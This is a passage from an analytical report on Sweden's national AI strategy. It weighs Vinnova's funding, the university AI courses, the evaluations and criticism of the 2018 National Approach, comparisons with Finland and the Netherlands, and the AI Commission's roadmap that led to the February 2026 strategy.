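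A smaller scheme, "Start your AI journey", paid for organisations' first AI projects. The first call, Vinnova's *Starta er AI-resa* (2019), was open to public bodies and to small and medium-sized companies. The OECD counts 51 projects that received SEK 500,000 each, or SEK 25.5 million in all. The grants lowered the cost of trying AI for companies that had never used it, a kind of incentive that the National Approach had left out.

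The OECD estimates that Vinnova has put about SEK 2 billion into more than 800 AI projects since 2009, including about SEK 1.5 billion since the start of 2019. If the count runs to the end of 2024, the funding since 2019 averages about SEK 250 million a year. Vinnova's own count for 2011 to March 2018 averages about SEK 80 million a year. Some of the increase may only reflect more applicants describing their projects as AI, but that probably doesn't explain all of a threefold rise.

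The OECD also reports that SEK 1.3 billion of the SEK 1.5 billion went to small and medium-sized companies. This is hard to believe if it means money paid to those companies, because only about SEK 200 million would be left for everyone else, and AI Sweden alone received most of that. The figure may include the full budgets of projects in which at least one of them took part.

### Assignments to other bodies

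Burden and colleagues searched the government's website for AI assignments and found assignments worth about SEK 200 million for 2018–2022. Nearly SEK 80 million of this was for one assignment for twelve agencies to start building a shared platform for digital services. The search also picked up a project to record the testimony of Holocaust survivors for Swedish museums. The total therefore overstates government spending on AI, although the search may also have missed assignments that do not use the term.

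Vinnova received a small share of this money. In 2021, Vinnova and the Swedish Agency for Economic and Regional Growth received SEK 16.5 million to help research-intensive startups grow. DIGG received SEK 35 million between 2019 and 2022 for work on open data that would support AI in the public sector. In June 2019, the government asked Statistics Sweden to measure how many organisations used AI, a question Vinnova had not had time to answer properly in 2018.

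The government cited the National Approach more readily in assignments to these other bodies than in its largest one to Vinnova. The Swedish Government's *Uppdrag att öka den offentliga förvaltningens förmåga att tillgängliggöra öppna data*, which concerned DIGG's work, quotes the strategy's goal. The government also cited the strategy when it asked the Swedish Higher Education Authority and the regional growth agency to improve the supply of advanced digital skills. It planned SEK 18 million for that work up to 2022. These citations show where the government saw a connection, but they don't prove that the strategy caused the assignments, since officials routinely cite earlier policies to support new ones.

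### Further education, from priority to permanent funding

Further education offers the best evidence that Vinnova influenced spending through the National Approach. It was Vinnova's first priority, and the government named the agency when it described the need in the National Approach. On 14 June 2018, the education ministry gave six state universities two assignments to carry out with Chalmers. One was to set up a shared "knowledge platform" for AI, and the other was to develop and run courses for people already in work. In its decision on the courses, the government wrote that the National Approach had singled out further education as especially important, but it did not mention Vinnova.

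On 15 February 2018, three days after the interim report was due, the government had already asked Vinnova to pilot short, flexible university courses for specialists (Swedish Government, *Uppdrag att genomföra pilotprojekt för flexibla korta kurser för yrkesverksamma specialister*, 2018). It can hardly have prepared that decision in response to the report. In March the seven universities sent the government their own proposal (Lindgren, Danielsson and colleagues, *AI Competence for Sweden vid Umeå Universitet*, 2020). Vinnova's analysis may have helped the proposal succeed, but the universities had good reason to ask for the money anyway.

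The published sums look inconsistent. Burden and colleagues give SEK 6 million for the platform and SEK 26 million for the courses, SEK 32 million in all, while the OECD gives EUR 4 million for 2018–2019, or roughly SEK 40 million. The likely explanation is Chalmers, which is a limited company and which the government paid under a separate agreement. In Umeå University's *An additional 20 million for AI competence* (2019), the amount for 2019 is SEK 20 million for all seven universities. The six state universities were to get SEK 16 million of that, which leaves SEK 4 million for Chalmers. If Chalmers received the same in 2018, the totals agree:

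| SEK million | 2018 | 2019 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, six state universities | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Courses, six state universities | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Chalmers (inferred) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| All seven universities | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The money was new to the universities but came from existing state appropriations for business development and information technology. It did not change how the state normally pays for teaching, which Vinnova had identified as an obstacle.

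This had visible effects at Umeå. Lindgren and colleagues count more than 1,250 participants in activities the initiative arranged or joined there in 2018–2019, and the university prepared a new master's programme in AI. But the university had no organisation for giving short courses to the general public, and teachers gave them when they had time. It was unclear who would pay for the courses in future. Chalmers, KTH and Linköping had mainly developed courses that employers would pay for, which is a more durable solution but less useful to people whose employers are not interested.

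The government returned to the problem in 2025 and funded seven institutions to develop short AI courses for professionals. *Ten AI courses under development following government assignment* (Sedelius, 2025) lists Lund as the coordinator, with Halmstad and Luleå taking part in place of Gothenburg and Umeå. According to the Swedish Government's action plan, the 2026 budget made this level of funding permanent, almost eight years after Vinnova's advice.

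## How participants and evaluators judged the strategy

In June 2023, two researchers at RISE published what they called a first evaluation of the National Approach. Burden and colleagues had seen no obvious earlier attempt to assess it. Most of the other judgements come from people who wanted it replaced.

### The RISE evaluation

The researchers read official reports and international rankings, and interviewed ten people who had helped shape or carry out Swedish AI policy. Two were officials who had driven the policy in 2017–2019, one of them at the Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation. The others were a Vinnova director who headed its innovation management department from 2017 to 2021, three people from AI Sweden, the chair of the Wallenberg research programme on AI (WASP), and three managers at RISE itself.

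Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers took notes but made no recordings, quoted no one by name, and let the interviewees comment on the final draft. They acknowledged that they were not neutral, since they took part in work connected with the strategy. Most of the interviewees also had reason to want more public money for AI, and none represented a municipality or a region.

The evaluation is therefore better evidence of what insiders remembered than of whether the strategy worked. The researchers interviewed people from both Vinnova and the ministry, but their account of the interviews does not cover how the ministry used Vinnova's analysis, which makes the evaluation less useful for judging Vinnova's influence.

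The interviewees remembered broad agreement at the start that WASP would take care of basic research and that the government should add digital infrastructure, AI courses for professionals, coordination, and ways to move skills from the private to the public sector. If they remembered correctly, support for further education was widespread and the idea did not come from Vinnova alone. They may have forgotten disagreements after five years, but the universities' March 2018 proposal supports their account.

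Interviewees also remembered having to move quickly. The government had to launch something and find some initial money for it, and one interviewee compared the first years to learning to run while putting on your shoes. This fits the timetable, since the government adopted the strategy less than five months after asking Vinnova for an analysis. Some felt the same urgency in 2023 and thought it better to get a new strategy quickly than to study what kind Sweden needed. That preference is questionable if haste was one reason the first strategy lacked targets.

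The interviewees were less satisfied with what followed. Few organisations were willing to follow others' lead, though many wanted to lead themselves. Without a clear political vision or shared resources, public bodies often paid for small projects of their own, such as chatbots. One interviewee asked where the public sector's equivalent of WASP's SEK 6 billion was. In one interview, someone suggested that about SEK 50 million would achieve a lot in public administration if several agencies used it to develop common working methods and shared services such as translation and transcription.

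### What the critics found missing

The most common complaint about the National Approach is its lack of funding. Burden and colleagues found no dedicated resources in it, and the OECD notes that it had no budget. The government's 2017 digital strategy had a budget, a responsible authority and figures for broadband coverage, so the government could have included similar details in 2018.

The lack of concrete measures drew criticism earlier, though little of it survives in print. Searches of the Swedish press and of parliamentary motions from 2018 and 2019 found none, but they did not cover interpellations or written questions to ministers. Samuel Jonsson was an early critic in *Hur ska Sverige klara AI-vågen?* ("How will Sweden cope with the AI wave?", 2019), a report for the youth wing of the Moderates, who were then in opposition. He objected that the government had no concrete proposals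 for adapting the labour market or the education system to AI, and he thought the opposition was doing almost nothing either.

Jonsson overlooked the university courses of 2018–2019, but their funding was temporary. He was right about the labour market. He also complained, mostly fairly, that the government wanted Sweden to lead on ethics without naming the principles that sustainable AI should rest on. The government listed qualities such as safety and transparency, but its definition also required AI to be "ethical" without explaining what that meant. In 2023 Burden and colleagues were still recommending that Sweden define sustainable and ethical AI.

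The criticism that nobody was in charge comes mainly from the AI Commission (2024), which the government appointed in December 2023 to propose ways to strengthen Swedish AI. After more than 200 meetings with people from companies, public bodies and other organisations, the commission concluded that national governance of AI was unclear and fragmented. It cited the National Approach as an example of the strategies that governments often use for issues that cross ministries, and noted that these are not binding. Responsibility for AI had also moved from the enterprise ministry to the infrastructure minister after the 2018 election, and the AI Commission came under the finance ministry.

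Burden and colleagues also found that the strategy had no evaluation criteria and no explicit targets "beyond being best". That phrase overstates the government's aim for AI, which was only for Sweden to be a leader. "Best in the world" was parliament's older goal for digitalisation. The researchers suggested that the lack of criteria and resources might explain why the National Audit Office did not mention the strategy in its 2021 follow-up to its review of digital public administration. The lack of criteria may be the most serious of the four gaps, because the government could add money, measures and a responsible agency later but could not go back and measure how things stood in 2018.

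Some writers doubt that the document is a strategy. Larsson and Ledendal wrote in *AI i offentlig sektor* (2022) that it was the closest thing Sweden had to an official strategy, but was not one. They cited an earlier report from Growth Analysis, a government agency that evaluates growth policy, which made the same point. They also cited a comparison of Nordic countries in which the document appeared less substantial than the neighbouring countries' strategies. Vinnova, which had helped to inform the policy, was the main funder of their work. Burden and colleagues called the document a strategy because Sweden had submitted it to the EU as one, and thought the name did not really matter.

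Other organisations tried to supply the missing detail. In February 2021, a network led by RISE published a 25-point AI Agenda for Sweden, which started from the National Approach and built on Vinnova's report. Burden and colleagues trace seven later AI-related government assignments to discussions within this network. Vinnova's analysis may therefore have influenced policy by a second route, outside the strategy. But the network also drew on EU guidelines and several other reports. RISE also helps to fund the network, so the researchers may have been inclined to see results.

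### Strategies without money in Sweden and Finland

Burden and colleagues answer the complaint about money by pointing to other Swedish strategies. In 2018 the government adopted a position on cancer that referred to existing work and promised no new funds. In 2022 its agreement with the regions, which run Swedish health care, included more money to shorten queues for cancer treatment. The life science strategy was also ambitious but had no dedicated resources. In their view, a strategy gives the government a reason to fund more specific measures later. The OECD describes something similar for AI, which the government steered partly through allocations in the yearly budget bill.

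The comparison shows that the National Approach was normal for Sweden, but it does not show that this way of working is effective. The evaluation gives no example of later money for life science. In AI, the university courses fit the pattern well, but the much larger Advanced Digitalisation programme does not, because the government expanded it without mentioning the strategy. The defence also applies only to the budget, since setting targets and naming a responsible agency would have cost very little.

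Some Swedish interviewees admired how Finland had handled AI, especially its overall strategy and governance, though a few doubted how much had happened in practice. According to NordForsk's *National AI Strategies in the Nordic Countries*, the Finnish economy ministry published its strategy in October 2017, two months before the Swedish government asked Vinnova for an analysis.

Finland's strategy had no specific budget for research and innovation programmes either. But Business Finland, the country's innovation funding agency, ran an AI programme from 2018 to 2021 worth EUR 235 million, including the companies' own investment. It supported 347 projects averaging EUR 677,000. Business Finland credits the programme with more than doubling staff numbers at Finnish AI companies and increasing their exports 2.5-fold, to EUR 280 million by the end of 2020. These figures do not show how much the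 companies would have grown without the programme.

Heikki Ailisto of VTT, a Finnish research institute, wrote the Finnish part of the evaluation and was more reserved. Ailisto found that the national strategy programmes had put AI on decision-makers' agendas but had limited direct impact, because they had neither the mandate nor the resources to carry out their own recommendations. They also had no way to follow up. Critics found much the same faults in Sweden.

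The two countries therefore differed less in their strategies than in what their innovation agencies did next. Business Finland had a large, dedicated AI programme from 2018. Vinnova spread its money over AI Sweden, many separate projects and a broader digitalisation programme. The two countries' spending is hard to compare because the Finnish total includes what companies paid.

Burden and colleagues also compared Sweden with the Netherlands, where a state fund gave an AI programme called AiNed EUR 204.5 million over seven years. They considered this roughly equal to WASP's funding per year. From the three countries, they concluded that examining the international rankings more closely would explain Sweden's decline in them better than looking for another kind of strategy or more research money. This is a lot to conclude from three cases. The comparison with WASP also makes the Swedish state's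 spending look larger than it is, because the Wallenberg foundation pays SEK 4.9 billion of the programme's SEK 6.2 billion.

### The use of AI in companies and public bodies

Statistics Sweden surveyed the use of AI in 2019 and 2021. The company figures cover only those with at least ten employees.

| Share using AI, percent | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| Public bodies, all | 22.5 | 26.6 |
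| Regions | 55 | 65 |
| Municipalities | 18.9 | 23.7 |
| National agencies | 25.0 | 27.1 |

Burden and colleagues count this as progress since the strategy. Progress was slow among companies, at about one percentage point over two years, and the ten-point rise among regions represents two more regions.

The figures cannot show that the strategy helped. Both surveys came after 2018, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. Statistics Sweden also switched to new questions from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, for at least part of the 2021 survey. Respondents judged for themselves whether they used AI. Even an accurately measured increase could have come from better and cheaper technology, which was available in every country regardless of its government's strategy.

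A Growth Analysis study of 3,670 of the companies shows how such figures can mislead. Companies that used AI in 2019 were 7 percent more productive than the others in 2020, but they had already been about 5 percent more productive in 2014–2018. Some may have adopted AI that early, but it is more likely that productive companies were quicker to adopt it.

The surveys are more useful for checking Vinnova's diagnosis. In 2021, companies named lack of expertise more often than any other obstacle, and 21 percent of large companies named it. A lack of staff skills was also the main difficulty for municipalities, regions and national agencies. Vinnova had evidently identified a real problem when it made further education its first priority, and the courses of 2018–2019 had not solved it. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how many organisations use AI today.

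### The AI Commission's roadmap

By 2023, politicians from different parties were dissatisfied with the strategy. In *Uppdatering av Sveriges AI-strategi*, a parliamentary motion from 2023/24, Magnusson and Rud Pedersen asked for a prompt update of the strategy, which their own party, the Social Democrats, had adopted in government. In *En tillförlitlig, konkurrenskraftig och hållbar svensk AI-politik*, from the same session, Farivar asked on behalf of the Sweden Democrats for a national AI plan and a national AI board.

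The AI Commission had until July 2025 to report but finished in November 2024 because it thought the political decisions were urgent. It relied heavily on Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, in which Sweden fell from 17th in 2023 to 25th in 2024, out of 83 countries. Sweden ranked 57th for government strategy, by far its lowest rank in any of the index's seven areas.

Nordström and other Moderate members of parliament cited the same figure in *Uppdatering av Sveriges AI-strategi*, a 2024/25 motion with the same title as the Social Democrats' motion. They argued that an outdated and deficient strategy was pulling Sweden down the ranking and could drive away investment and talent. Government strategy is part of the index, so a weak strategy lowers the ranking almost by definition, but a better document would not necessarily lead more organisations to use AI. Rankings also vary widely. In 2021,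 with the National Approach in force, the consultancy Oxford Insights placed Sweden sixth in the world for its government's readiness to use AI in public services.

The AI Commission made 75 proposals, costing about SEK 16.7 billion in total over ten years. The largest share, about SEK 6.6 billion, was for centres of excellence, doctoral training and research posts. The commission estimated costs year by year, which neither Vinnova nor the government had done in 2018. It wanted the government to report on progress every year, using indicators from the Tortoise index. It also wanted the government to set up a task force in the Prime Minister's Office for at least five years, at SEK 35 million a year.

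The task force would have made governance more centralised. The commission argued that Sweden's habit of delegating to agencies, regions and municipalities works well in normal times but is too slow for a technology that affects every sector at once. A year earlier, Burden and colleagues had instead recommended that the next strategy embrace this pluralism, because it lets public bodies try different approaches when nobody knows which is best and keeps decisions close to the people they affect.

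The industry association TechSverige took a position in between. Its *Nutid och framtid för AI* (2024) summarises a series of roundtables whose participants called for government leadership. But the association concluded that Sweden needed to use AI to improve policy in all other areas, and did not need a special AI policy.

The people who disagree are partly talking about different things. Burden and Stenberg also wanted shared computing resources and shared services, which hundreds of public bodies would probably struggle to build without a central decision-maker. The case for central control is much weaker for decisions about what a hospital or a school should use AI for.

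### The strategy of February 2026

On 20 February 2026 the government presented a new strategy, which formally replaced the National Approach. Government Offices of Sweden's *Sweden's AI Strategy* (2026) names the AI Commission's roadmap and the digitalisation strategy for 2025–2030 as its basis. It does not name Vinnova's analysis, which was by then almost eight years old, or AI Sweden's *An AI Strategy for Sweden* (2024), a proposal from the centre that Vinnova funds.

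On paper, the new strategy addresses several of the earlier complaints. An annexed action plan lists measures, timeframes and responsible actors. Two agencies, DIGG and the Post and Telecom Authority, are to support the work, and the government will review the strategy every year. The strategy has a section on the labour market, which the government had dropped in 2018 despite Vinnova's advice. For ethical principles, the government refers to the EU's AI Act, UNESCO guidelines and a Council of Europe convention. This largely answers Jonsson's complaint, although he had wanted Sweden to set the principles itself.

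Funding is still a weak point because the strategy has no overall budget. Some of the measures were also already in place. The first two entries in the Swedish edition of the action plan, Regeringen's *Handlingsplan för Sveriges AI-strategi*, are councils that the government had already set up to reduce the regulatory burden on companies and bring their views into EU lawmaking earlier.

The main goal is for Sweden to be among the world's top ten AI nations. The government does not say which ranking it means, so this may be no easier to measure than being "a leader". Sweden was well outside the top ten in the 2024 Tortoise index and comfortably inside it in the 2021 Oxford Insights index. Unless the government chooses an index in advance, it will probably be able to find one that shows success.

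The government adopted the AI Commission's idea of an "AI workshop", where public bodies can develop and share AI tools, and wants it fully running by 2030. The strategy does not include the proposed task force in the Prime Minister's Office. Its omission was one of AI Sweden's main objections (2026). AI Sweden's policy director, Mikael Ljungblom, whom the RISE researchers had interviewed three years earlier, welcomed the goals but said the measures announced so far would not be enough to reach them. He called for significant investment and a permanent central function in the Government Offices.

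AI Sweden could expect to benefit from more investment, so its call for money deserves somewhat less weight. It has less to gain from a central function in the Government Offices, and the AI Commission had wanted something similar. However, the commission's support is not fully independent, because Martin Svensson of AI Sweden was a member.

Sweden held a parliamentary election in September 2026, seven months after the government presented the 2026 AI strategy. The OECD's database of AI policies still described the strategy as the country's national framework after an OECD analyst updated the entry, *Sweden's AI Strategy* (2026), on 26 November. This suggests that nobody had formally replaced the strategy by then, but it is weak evidence of whether the government will fund it. A strategy can stay in force without guiding policy, as the National Approach seems to have done after the change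 of government in 2022. The first yearly review and the next budget will better show whether the 2026 strategy still guides policy.
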